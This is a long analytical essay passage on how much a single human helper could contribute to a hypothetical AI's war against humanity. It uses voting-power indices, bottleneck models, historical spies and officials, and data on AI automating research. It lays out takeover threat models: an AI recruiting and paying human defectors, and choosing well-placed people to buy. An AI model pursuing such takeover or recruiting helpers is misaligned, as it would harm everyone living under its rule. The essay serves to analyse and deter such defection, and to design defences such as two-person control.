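In a 2008 voting experiment, John Duffy and Margit Tavits asked participants how likely their vote was to decide the outcome, and paid them for accuracy. People who thought it more likely were more willing to pay the cost of voting. Many greatly overestimated the chance, even after repeated elections, although some learned from experience. The students in Bonn also overestimated how likely their choices were to be decisive, in their case about mice and donations.

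Outside the laboratory, people's beliefs about whether their vote matters are barely linked to turnout. After a 2010 election for the Massachusetts state legislature ended in an exact tie, officials held it again. For a field experiment on the rerun, Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler reminded some voters of the tie. The reminder had little effect on turnout, and that effect came mainly from people who already voted frequently.

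In the 2010 elections for US state governors, Alan Gerber and colleagues showed some voters polls that suggested a close race and others polls that suggested a comfortable lead. The polls changed how close voters expected the race to be, but those who expected a close race were no more likely to vote. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect. Most voters seem to vote for reasons that do not depend on deciding the result, such as duty or habit.

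This evidence suggests that many people ignore the thought that their own act changes nothing, even when it is nearly true. It also suggests that telling people their choice might decide the outcome may not change what they do. But voters give up far less than a would-be defector who turns down a fortune.

Protesting can demand more of people than voting does. In 1989 Steven Finkel, Edward Muller and Karl-Dieter Opp reported on surveys of a national sample in West Germany and of two communities where protest was common. People who were dissatisfied with public policy were more likely to protest if they thought their own participation could make a difference. Like the participants in the laboratory, many seemed to think they had more influence than one person in a large movement is likely to have. But it is hard to tell from a survey whether the belief came before the protesting, and taking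 part may itself persuade people that they matter.

Some people also care about who does a good deed, not just whether it gets done. The experiment in *Let George Do It* separates volunteers who want to do a costly good deed themselves from "last-resort" volunteers, who step in only if nobody else will. Similarly, the people who refused to harm the mice, whatever they expected others to do, may have wanted to avoid doing the harm themselves even if someone else would do it.

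### Making individuals responsible again

If people behave worse when they feel replaceable, an organisation can try to make them less replaceable. Falk and colleagues recommend giving individuals clear responsibility for particular decisions. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, a limit of three units per trader prevented the complete collapse, because nobody could take over everything a more scrupulous trader had turned down.

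How individual choices combine to produce an outcome also matters. Refusal broke down in the model of the mouse experiment because one acceptance was enough to cause the harm. If all eight members had to accept before any mouse died, a refusal would change the outcome only when the other seven accepted. A refusal would then be more likely to decide the outcome as acceptance spread, just as a vote is when other people abstain. A government that feared defection could apply this by equipping data centres so that a hall stays connected only if two technicians both choose to keep it so. Each technician would then know that her refusal would disconnect the hall even if the other gave in.

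Something similar to the diffusion of responsibility among people occurs in teams of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, from November 2026, Srinivasan and colleagues studied why such teams sometimes act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference arose because agents in a team did fewer checks and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. Letting the agents talk in a group or criticise one another's work did not reliably fix this, but putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did a written safety specification from the coordinating agent.

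### From ten euros to a war

The experiments show that a belief about one's own importance can change behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people would betray their own side. In a war with an AI, the reward and the harm would both be far larger, and we can't tell from a choice between €10 and eight mice which increase would matter more to people.

The estimate that 13.6% refuse whatever they expect others to do has the same limitation, because it describes students who were offered €10. Some of them might accept €10 million. The experiment also didn't test loyalty to family or country, so many of the students who took the €10 might still refuse to help an enemy at any price.

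Participants also harmed only others, by giving up the lives of mice or donations to strangers, and their choice did not affect their own lives afterwards. If the AI won, the technician and everyone she cares about would have to live under it. She would also be breaking the law and risking punishment, whereas the students chose between two options that a university offered them and were paid in sealed envelopes so that nobody could tell what they had chosen. These differences should make defection rarer than selfish choices in a laboratory.

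Other differences point the opposite way. A person in a war may be frightened, in debt or angry with her own government, and may have weeks to talk herself into accepting. Most participants were students who spent an hour or two in a laboratory and could not talk to one another. Holzmann's sample was much more like the general population, but the amounts at stake, which started at 75 cents for the apples, were even less like a defector's reward.

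Even a good estimate of the average person's loyalty would have limited use, because an AI could keep looking until it found less loyal people.

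## What an unusually skilled or well-placed person adds

An AI that can choose its helpers would look for people who are useful as well as disloyal. Someone with a rare skill, or sole access to an important system, can matter far more than the average helper, and sometimes far more than the size of their contribution suggests. Researchers have measured what happens to research groups and countries when such people suddenly disappear, and some of the losses last for decades. Individual cases like that of the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs are harder to interpret, because historians disagree about what would have happened without these people, and history books leave out most of those who made no difference.

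### Influence and weight

Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, describes a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. A proposal needs a simple majority, so any two members can pass it and no member can pass it alone. The member with 15% therefore has as much influence as the one with 48%. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, describe four members with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. The member with 2 votes can never change a majority decision, while each of the three larger members decides the result whenever the other two larger members disagree.

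A large contribution can also matter more than its size suggests. Suppose the AI needs five units of computing power to break a military code before dawn. An engineer runs a centre with four units, and four technicians each run a room with one. Neither the engineer alone nor the four technicians together can supply enough, so the AI needs the engineer and at least one technician.

The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf popularized in 1965, is a person's chance of being pivotal if everyone else decides by tossing a fair coin. The engineer is pivotal unless all four technicians refuse, which happens one time in 16, so his chance is 15/16. A technician is pivotal only if the engineer helps and the other three technicians refuse, so his chance is 1/2 × 1/8, or 1/16.

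The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed another index in 1954. In it, people join one at a time in a random order, and the pivotal person is the one who brings the total up to the threshold. The engineer is pivotal if he comes second, third, fourth or fifth, which gives him an index of 4/5. If he comes first, the technician after him is pivotal, so the four technicians split the remaining 1/5 equally and get 1/20 each.

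| | Share of the computing power | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1/2 | 15/16 | 4/5 |
| Each technician | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/20 |

The engineer has four times as much computing power as a technician but 15 or 16 times as much influence. His advantage depends on how many units the AI needs. If it needed all eight, any single refusal would stop it, and the engineer would have no more influence than a technician.

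People can also gain influence by acting together. *How Much Does a Vote Count* (Gelman and Katz, 2001) gives an example in which nine voters decide by coin toss, and each has a 27% chance of being pivotal. If three of them agree to vote for whatever the majority of the three prefers, each member's chance rises to 39%, and each outsider's falls to 16%. A group of five would control every decision, leaving the other four voters with no influence. A technician whose two closest colleagues will go along with the majority of the three may therefore matter more than one with an identical hall who decides alone.

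### What the indices assume

The Banzhaf index uses the coin-toss model of elections, in which support is known to be exactly 50%. Napel notes that the Shapley–Shubik index corresponds to complete ignorance about the level of support. It gives a person's chance of being pivotal if everyone has the same probability of joining and that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

Gelman and colleagues argue that real votes do not fit the coin-toss assumption behind the Banzhaf index and similar measures. (They class the Shapley–Shubik index separately, as a measure of how people divide the gains from a bargain.) If people voted by tossing coins, their choices would average out, and large elections would be much closer in percentage terms than small ones. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in the 2000 presidential election, so under that assumption its result would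 have been about a sixth as variable. In fact, results in large states are about as hard to predict as results in small ones.

To test the assumption, they compared the winning margin with the number of voters in every state's presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. Under the coin-toss model, the percentage margin should be proportional to the number of voters raised to the power −0.5. The best-fitting exponent was −0.16, and the exponents for American legislatures and European national elections were also closer to 0 than to −0.5. These results support the 1/N rule over the coin-toss model.

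This is because a recession or a scandal moves many voters at once. To check this, Gelman and colleagues took presidential results from congressional districts, removed each year's national swing and shuffled the districts at random into imaginary states. The exponent was then −0.494, almost exactly what the coin-toss model predicts.

Potential helpers of an AI would also react to the same news, which changes how much the engineer matters. Suppose the four technicians are so alike that either all will help or all will refuse, with an even chance of each. The engineer is then pivotal half the time. A technician who is considering going against the other three is pivotal if the engineer helps and those three refuse, which has a chance of 1/4. The engineer is therefore only twice as likely to be pivotal as a technician, down from fifteen times. But if everyone independently has a 90% chance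 of helping, the engineer's chance of being pivotal is 99.99% and a technician's is 0.09%, a ratio of more than a thousand to one.

*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* describes an experiment designed to measure the power of blocks of votes. Participants negotiated in online chat rooms that excluded almost every political force except vote trading. Two standard indices reflected the participants' power, while other indices and simple proportionality did not. This result is compatible with the criticism, because an index can describe the bargaining position that a set of rules creates without realistically estimating the chance of being pivotal. The engineer might use an index to guess how much he could demand from the AI, but to work out his effect on the war he would need evidence about what the technicians will do.

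### Dividing credit and making decisions

The Shapley–Shubik index is a special case of the Shapley value, which divides credit by averaging what each person adds over every possible order of joining. If all five people help the AI break the code, the engineer gets four fifths of the credit and each technician gets a twentieth. Yet if one technician had refused, the AI would still have had seven units, two more than it needed. So a technician who knows that everyone else has already helped also knows that her marginal contribution is zero, even though she would get a twentieth of the credit.

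Marginal contributions need not add up to the total. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post that defends Parfit's criticism of the share-of-the-total view, describes two people whose acts together save two lives, although neither act would have saved anyone alone. Each person would have acted whatever the other did. The post argues that each should count the act as saving two lives rather than one. The two figures can add up to four without contradiction, because each counts the lives that would have been lost if that person alone had stayed at home.

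Someone who chooses the act that earns the most credit can do less good. Suppose an engineer on the human side can either finish a two-person repair that will save 30 people or do a different job alone that will save 20. Her colleague has already done his half of the repair. Under the Shapley value, she gets credit for 15 lives if she finishes the repair and 20 if she does the other job. But if she chooses the other job for the credit, ten more people die.

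Marginal contributions can also mislead people who have not yet settled what each will do. Suppose her colleague has not started and could also save 20 people by working alone. If each assumes the other will work on the repair, each sees that joining it saves 30 people and leaving it saves only 20. They will both choose the repair, although they could have saved 40 people by working separately. They need to compare plans for the two of them together, which neither measure does.

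*Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) considers Parfit's objections and outlines an impossibility theorem about dividing credit. It resembles Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Every rule for dividing credit has some unwelcome property, so people have to choose which one to accept. An AI dividing a reward among its helpers would face that choice, and a court dividing damages might too. A person deciding whether to help can avoid it, because she needs to know only what her own help would change.

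### One weak link

The computing example treats every unit of help as alike. Many plans instead consist of different tasks that must all succeed. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models production of this kind. The name comes from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. In the model, expected output is

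k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where n is the number of tasks, k is the amount of capital, and α is how strongly output responds to capital. Each q is the share of the product's value that survives, on average, one worker's performance of a task. B is the output per worker, with one unit of capital, if nobody makes a mistake. Because the formula multiplies the q's together, a single zero makes the whole product worthless.

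Suppose the AI has a plan with ten tasks and can do nine itself, each with a 99% chance of success. The tenth requires a person to enter a guarded building and fit a device by hand. With a helper who succeeds half the time, the plan has a 46% chance of working. With one who succeeds 95% of the time, it has an 87% chance. If the AI succeeded at each of its nine tasks only 70% of the time, replacing the first helper with the second would raise the plan's chance of working by less than two percentage points.

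The AI's strength therefore makes the skilled helper more important in this example, because its ability to do everything else makes the one remaining task so valuable. The tenth task is a bottleneck, an input that a plan requires and that is hard to get elsewhere. If the AI could build a robot to fit the device, or find a plan that did not need the building, she would no longer be important.

Kremer assumes that a firm cannot make up for poor quality with quantity, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a second kind of job to the model, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. Renting servers for the AI is probably a job of this kind, because an AI with several careless helpers could make up for their carelessness by opening more accounts.

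The chance to try again also reduces the value of skill. Five independent attempts by people who each succeed half the time give a 97% chance of at least one success. But if the first failure would alert the guards, the AI gets only one attempt. Kremer also considers work done in stages, where people can discard a faulty product before doing more work on it. The most skilled people then do the last stages, since a mistake there destroys the most work. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and he added the face and hands himself.

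The same formula applies to resistance. A person who controls a necessary step and quietly does it badly can ruin a plan even if thousands of others do their parts well.

### Scientists who died suddenly

Models like these cannot show how hard real people are to replace. Comparing teams before and after someone leaves is often misleading, because people tend to leave projects that are already failing. Researchers have therefore looked for departures unrelated to the work.

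Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, and whose deaths colleagues could not have foreseen. They chose them from an elite of 10,349 scientists, about 5% of the profession, identified by funding, citations, patents and honours. The average star had published 139 papers and worked with 47 of the other medical school scientists in the data.

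They then followed the stars' 5,267 co-authors and matched almost all of them with similar scientists whose own eminent co-authors had not died. After a star's death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for journal standing, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The decline became statistically clear only after three or four years, and it kept growing.

The co-authors lost the papers they would have written with the star, but they also published less other work. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the co-authors had lost a patron, since those whose stars had good connections to the main funding agency did not suffer more. The decline was steeper among co-authors who worked on topics similar to the star's, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas.

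If 47 co-authors each lose 5% to 8% of their output, the total equals the output of about two to four of them, and the star's own work is lost as well. Someone who counted only the star's own papers would miss this. But the effect on any one colleague was small and took years to develop. A person who supplies an AI with ideas might have a similarly wide influence in a long struggle, but much less in a war that lasts a month.

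A person's absence can also help others. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to research fields after a leading scientist died young. The scientist's collaborators published less, but outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leading scientist. So even when close colleagues cannot replace a person, a rival with a different approach may partly make up for the loss.

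### Scientists dismissed by the Nazis

Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* uses two events to compare the loss of people with the loss of facilities in German university departments. When the Nazis took power in 1933, they began dismissing Jewish and politically suspect scientists. Some departments lost many people and others none. Allied bombing later destroyed the buildings and equipment of some departments and spared others.

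Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction lasted for decades. Losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by only about 0.05 standard deviations, and bombed departments eventually recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than the average dismissal, partly because stars help a department attract other good scientists.

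Waldinger (2009) examined physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. It found that losing excellent colleagues in the same department did not make the remaining professors less productive, but losing excellent co-authors did. Another version of the study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of the local professors also mattered a great deal to doctoral students.

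Much scientific work in the 1930s needed little equipment, but an AI's success could depend heavily on computing power and factories. Someone who controls access to these may help the AI more than a brilliant scientist whose work it can do itself.

### National leaders who died in office

National leaders are among the best-placed people. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken examined 57 leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident. Economic growth changed significantly more around these deaths than at other times, which would not be expected if leaders had no effect on the economy. Their estimates imply that a leader who is one standard deviation better raises annual economic growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

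Some countries grew faster after their leader's death and others grew more slowly, and the study did not find that the dead leaders had been good for growth on average. The effect was strong under autocrats and weak or absent in democracies, where legislatures, courts and parties limit what one person can do.

In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken compared successful and failed attempts to assassinate national leaders since 1875. Whether a bullet kills its target is largely a matter of luck, so the two groups of countries should otherwise have been similar. They reported that a country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt.

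Much of a leader's influence therefore comes from rules that let one person decide. An official who can cut off the electricity on his own authority is in the same position as an autocrat. If two colleagues must approve the order, he may have much less to offer an AI, even with the same knowledge and title.

### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the British and American atomic bomb projects, began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941. At Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, he worked on implosion, which means setting off a nuclear explosion by compressing a ball of plutonium. In 1945 he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design. Fuchs acted from communist conviction and not for a reward, so he was not a defector, but his motive does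 not affect how much he added.

In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of the US Congress concluded that Fuchs and three other spies had brought the Soviet programme forward by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies a saving of roughly two years. Both figures include the work of other spies, and Fuchs's own share is harder to estimate.

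Other historians doubt that the design determined how soon the Soviet Union could test a bomb. The country could not test a plutonium bomb until it had made enough plutonium, and it was short of the uranium needed to do so. If Soviet physicists would have finished their own design in the meantime, Fuchs saved them work but not much time. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reportedly said that the uranium Soviet teams found in Germany in 1945 had saved about a year. The historian Alexei Kojevnikov has suggested that espionage helped mainly by sparing Soviet physicists some dangerous experiments to find out how much plutonium would sustain a chain reaction.

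Fuchs was also partly replaceable. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist at Los Alamos, independently told the Soviets about implosion. Yet Hall's reports may have made Fuchs's more valuable, because Soviet officials feared that the Americans were feeding them false information, and two sources who agreed were easier to believe. Some of the material's value was lost because Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief in charge of the project, showed it to only a few scientists and often used it to check the work of the others.

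If Fuchs had argued that the Soviet Union would get the bomb without him, he would almost certainly have been right. His help made it happen sooner. Historians also disagree about how much the months he saved mattered. Some think that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of South Korea in June 1950. Others give more weight to the communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea.

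### Jacob Lentz and René Carmille

Jacob Lentz was the Dutch civil servant in charge of inspecting population registers. Before the German invasion of May 1940, he designed an identity card that was very hard to forge, but the Dutch government rejected compulsory cards as contrary to national tradition. German experts considered his card better than their own country's, and the occupiers adopted it and made everyone over 14 carry one. Lentz also oversaw the registration of about 160,000 people whom the Germans classified as Jewish or partly Jewish.

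By the replacement formula, Lentz's skill seems to have made a difference. The Germans would almost certainly have introduced an identity card without him, but the gap between his card and the alternative was large. The better card made it harder for Jews and members of the resistance to live under false names. In March 1943 a resistance group blew up part of the Amsterdam population register so that officials could not check forged cards against it, and the Germans executed twelve of the people involved.

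René Carmille, a French army administrator, ran the punch-card statistics service of the Vichy government, which collaborated with Germany. He secretly used the service to prepare for mobilising a French army. According to the journalist Edwin Black in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), he also delayed work on a register of Jews and made sure his machines never recorded answers to a question about Jewish descent. The Germans arrested him in 1944, and he died in Dachau concentration camp in January 1945.

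About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with about a quarter of those in France. Black presents Lentz and Carmille as an important part of the explanation. In *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson also stress how population registers helped the persecutors in the Netherlands.

But the two countries differed in other ways. Germany did not occupy southern France until November 1942, and people in hiding could use the region's mountains and its borders with Spain and Switzerland. Vichy officials were more reluctant to hand over French citizens than foreign Jews. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, who compared the persecution in the Netherlands, Belgium and France, emphasise how the German police organised the deportations in each country. The sociologist Marnix Croes found that survival rates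 varied widely among Dutch municipalities. The card could have made hiding harder everywhere, but it cannot explain those differences, because people in every municipality had to carry the same one.

Carmille's effect is even less certain. The Paris police had their own card index of Jews, which officials under André Tulard had compiled from a 1940 census, and used it for the mass arrests of July 1942. Carmille's obstruction could not protect people already in that index. His own service had put the question about Jewish descent on a 1941 survey, and historians disagree about whether he always intended to prevent the use of the answers. He may have denied the Germans a national register that would have led them to many more people, or one they would never have managed to use.

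### The people whom history forgets

Fuchs, Lentz and Carmille are poor evidence about what a well-placed person usually adds, because writers chose them for their apparent importance. Suppose 1,000 officials secretly help an enemy. Ten each shorten the war by a year and the other 990 change nothing. Someone who reads only about the ten will think a well-placed helper shortens the war by a year, when the average for all 1,000 is less than four days.

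The studies of sudden deaths largely avoid this mistake. Azoulay and colleagues chose scientists for what they had achieved before they died, and included them whether or not anyone missed them afterwards. Jones and Olken did the same with leaders. We can still learn little about ordinary people from these studies, because the researchers deliberately studied people at the top of a profession or a government.

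People who mattered can also be missing from the historical record. A clerk who mislaid a crucial file may have told nobody, and intelligence services protect their best sources for decades. Officials have reasons to blame a spy for a rival's success, or to credit their own scientists with work that a spy made easier.

A defector who knows that he has much better access than most of the 1,000 officials should compare himself with people whose skills and access looked similar before anyone knew the result, rather than with the whole group. Besides Fuchs and Hall, the known Soviet sources at Los Alamos included David Greenglass, a machinist whose rough sketches added little to what Fuchs supplied, and Oscar Seborer, an engineer whose contribution is still unclear. All four worked at the same secret laboratory, but only Fuchs and Hall, the two physicists, are known to have given the Soviets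 much that they could use.

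## Estimating one person's contribution to an AI's success

Past spies and officials are an imperfect guide to what one person could do for an AI, because an AI would need different things from people and might eventually need nothing from them. A rough estimate can multiply three chances: that one kind of human help decides the contest, that this help would fall short without this person's part, and that nothing replaces that part in time. In two made-up examples, an ordinary helper has a 1 in 40 million chance of deciding who wins, and a well-placed helper has a 1 in 800 chance. The size of the AI's offer is weak evidence of which kind of helper someone is, because a very rich AI can overpay for ordinary help and a clever one can buy decisive help for almost nothing.

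### What people can supply

An AI that runs on servers has no body, so it needs a person or a robot to carry a package or replace a broken part. The law does not generally treat AI systems as persons, so an AI also needs people to own land or sign a lease. Some people have access, such as keys, passwords or the authority to approve an order. Others have expertise that nobody has written down, such as how an old power station behaves in very cold weather. A politician or a judge could protect the AI by arguing against a shutdown or delaying one.

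AI agents already pay for simple physical help. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an offer of $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington, and an agent helping to run a convention that paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low. In February 2026, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* examined 303 tasks on the RentAHuman marketplace. About a third came through channels meant for software, though people can use those too. The median pay was $25 and the median task had 29 applications, so one worker's refusal would rarely have stopped a task.

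YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, audited 779 tasks from late May. Almost half required action in the physical world, 31% asked for proof of the worker's identity, and 24% involved proof through an outside account. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer. RentAHuman hosted all but one of the tasks, while two rival sites together had only one. The people who run RentAHuman may therefore be much harder to replace than any worker on it, although an AI could also turn to ordinary freelance sites.

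### AI that needs no supporters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could end the need for human supporters. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI systems that surpassed the best human experts and controlled robots could do all of these people's work. Competition would push armies and companies to adopt such systems, and leaders would also want to because they could make the systems loyal to themselves. A very small group, or one person, could then seize and keep control of a country.

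Davidson and his co-authors write about people who use AI to take power, but their reasoning applies at least as well to an AI that takes power for itself. It also gives a defector less reason to expect a reward, because, as they point out, a new ruler could replace even the closest allies who had helped with the coup.

The argument depends on AI that Forethought describes as far beyond the systems of early 2025, and on machines that can do physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 after mass production, but building robots that could match people at every task would take significant technical progress. But a coup might not need an all-machine army. In the past, a few battalions have been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening.

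In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, an online post about the argument, a reader argues that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and cannot easily have other people control it at the same time. That could make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take over instead. The coup's leader might then have helped an AI more than anyone else ever had, without meaning to.

### When human help matters most

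The value of human help to an AI is the difference between its chance of winning with that help and its chance without it. These invented figures show how the difference might change as an AI becomes more capable:

| The AI's abilities | Chance of winning with human help | Chance without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can plan but can do little in the physical world | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
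| It controls some robots and data centres | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| It can build and defend everything it needs | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.1 points |

Help is worth most when the AI can use it well but still needs it. On these figures, that is also when the outcome is least certain.

The effect of early help can also grow. Money that a helper earns for the AI in the first month might pay for servers that earn more in the second. But the humans have longer to discover and undo early help. The AI also has longer to find a substitute for someone who refuses early, so a refusal on the last night may be harder to make up for.

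A bottleneck can also delay an AI without stopping it. If a project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 90 days of the work almost instantly, the project then takes about ten days. A person who delays the remaining work by a day now delays the project by a tenth instead of a hundredth. If AI then learns to do her part too, she can no longer delay it.

### How much AI research AI systems do

AI research seems to be partway through this process. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways to track how much of the work AI does. Campbell (2026) gives the main result in the title, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

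An outside assessment by the nonprofit METR followed in November. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speedup came from the help of AI itself. Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

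Progress is uneven across tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the work of coding agents inside the company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They were better at monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of complex tasks in the code that runs finished models. OpenAI called humans "still central" to AI development.

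People seem hardest to replace at finding new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published but the models had never seen. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. The test compared the models against only one human technique, so the result may not hold for others.

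A similar pattern appears in science generally. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for people to check AI's output. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has helped less with laboratory experiments.

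A researcher's value to an AI also depends on whether ideas or computing power limit progress. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this with a decade of data from four AI companies. Researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. If the second version is right, an AI that can run thousands of copies of itself as researchers will run short of chips before ideas. A technician who keeps a data hall connected might then help it more than a brilliant scientist would.

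### An estimate from three chances

Let δ again be the amount by which a person's help raises the AI's chance of winning. It is roughly the product of three numbers:

1. The chance that human help of this kind decides the contest. Someone who gives the AI an 80% chance with all such help and a 75% chance with none should use 0.05.
2. The chance that this person's part is the missing one, if such help does decide the contest.
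3. The chance that no human or AI replaces her part in time, if it is the missing one.

Take first an ordinary helper, who rents the AI a server. If 100,000 people offer similar help and nobody knows how much the AI needs, her chance of supplying the missing part is about 1 in 100,000. Since almost anybody could take her place, the chance that nobody does is perhaps 5%. The estimate is

0.05 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.000000025

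or 1 in 40 million. A well-placed helper might be one of about 20 people who each control something the AI could turn out to need. If there is an even chance that nobody could replace him in time, the estimate is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00125

or 1 in 800. His chance is 50,000 times hers, mostly because his part is 5,000 times more likely to be the missing one.

With eight billion people affected, her help has the same expected effect as imposing an AI victory on 200 people for certain, and his has the same expected effect as imposing it on ten million. For a selfish person who would lose the equivalent of $10 million if the AI won, the expected loss from helping would be 25 cents in her position and $12,500 in his.

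All of these inputs are guesses, and the next table changes them one at a time:

| Change | Ordinary helper | Well-placed helper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 800 |
| Human help has a 0.5% chance of deciding the contest | 1 in 400 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| Human help has a 20% chance of deciding the contest | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 |
| This person's part is ten times less likely to be missing | 1 in 400 million | 1 in 8,000 |
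| This person's part is ten times more likely to be missing | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 80 |
| The chance that nobody replaces it is 1% | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| The chance that nobody replaces it is 90% | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 440 |

None of these changes makes the ordinary helper as important as the well-placed one. The estimate depends most on which of the two a person is, and she may not know. Suppose she is 99% sure that she is an ordinary helper but thinks there is a 1% chance that her access is as important as in the second case. Her estimate should be the average of the two cases, weighted by those probabilities, which is about 1 in 80,000. That is 500 times the ordinary figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance.

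The three chances are also connected. Human help is most likely to decide the contest when the AI is struggling to find helpers, which is also when replacements are scarce. The ordinary helper might be right that the AI could replace her 95% of the time in general, but the figure might be only 70% when her help matters. Her chance of deciding the contest would then be six times higher, about 1 in 7 million.

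### An earlier or harsher victory

A helper can also change when the AI wins. Suppose the AI is certain to win, so that δ is zero, but its 100,000 ordinary helpers together bring its victory forward by ten weeks. Each helper brings it forward by about a minute on average, or by three seconds if the AI could replace 95% of that helper's work. Three seconds for each of eight billion people add up to about 760 years of life under human government. For comparison, if the 200 people in the earlier calculation each had 40 years left to live, they would lose a total of 8,000 years.

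A defector might answer that a shorter war kills fewer people. If the fighting kills 10,000 people a day, ending it three seconds sooner saves about a third of a life on average. Whether this outweighs the lost time depends on how bad the AI's rule would be. If the AI would go on to kill most people, an earlier victory would be a disaster. If it would govern mildly, the defector might be right that a quick defeat is best. But this argument works only if the humans can no longer win. While they still can, help that shortens the war also makes their defeat more likely.

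Some help mainly affects how much harm the AI does. A clerk who gives an AI that has already won the addresses of 300 people in hiding doesn't improve its chance of winning, but she may get all 300 killed. To estimate the harm she adds, she should consider how many people she exposes and the chance that the AI would have found them anyway.

### What an offer reveals

A sensible buyer does not pay for something it believes to be worthless, so an offer is some evidence that a person's help matters. How much evidence depends on what the payment costs the AI. Let W be the value of victory to the AI, r the reward, and P its chance of winning. If it pays only after it wins, and keeps its promises, the offer makes sense when δ is at least about

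P × r / W

An AI that had an 80% chance of winning, and expected to control $500 trillion if it won, could profitably promise $10 million to someone whose help raised that chance by only 1 in 60 million. The technician could therefore be offered what seems to her a fortune and still be an ordinary helper. If the AI doesn't intend to keep its promise, the promise costs it nothing and is even weaker evidence of how much her help matters.

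The same $10 million paid in advance is much better evidence. An AI with $1 billion to spend during the war might expect that money to raise its chance of winning by five percentage points. The payment is 1% of that budget, so if the AI spends its money equally well everywhere, it must expect the technician's help to raise its chance of winning by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000.

Either figure reflects only what the AI believes, which may be wrong. The AI may also be paying for something other than her work. The weaker side can lose far more from a desertion than the stronger side gains from a recruit, so an AI might pay an engineer just to stop him from helping the humans. It might also want other people to hear that he has changed sides.

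Low pay is better evidence that a person is easy to replace than that their work is unimportant. A task on RentAHuman may be essential to a project and still pay $25, because dozens of people will do it for that.

### Buying people who are not pivotal

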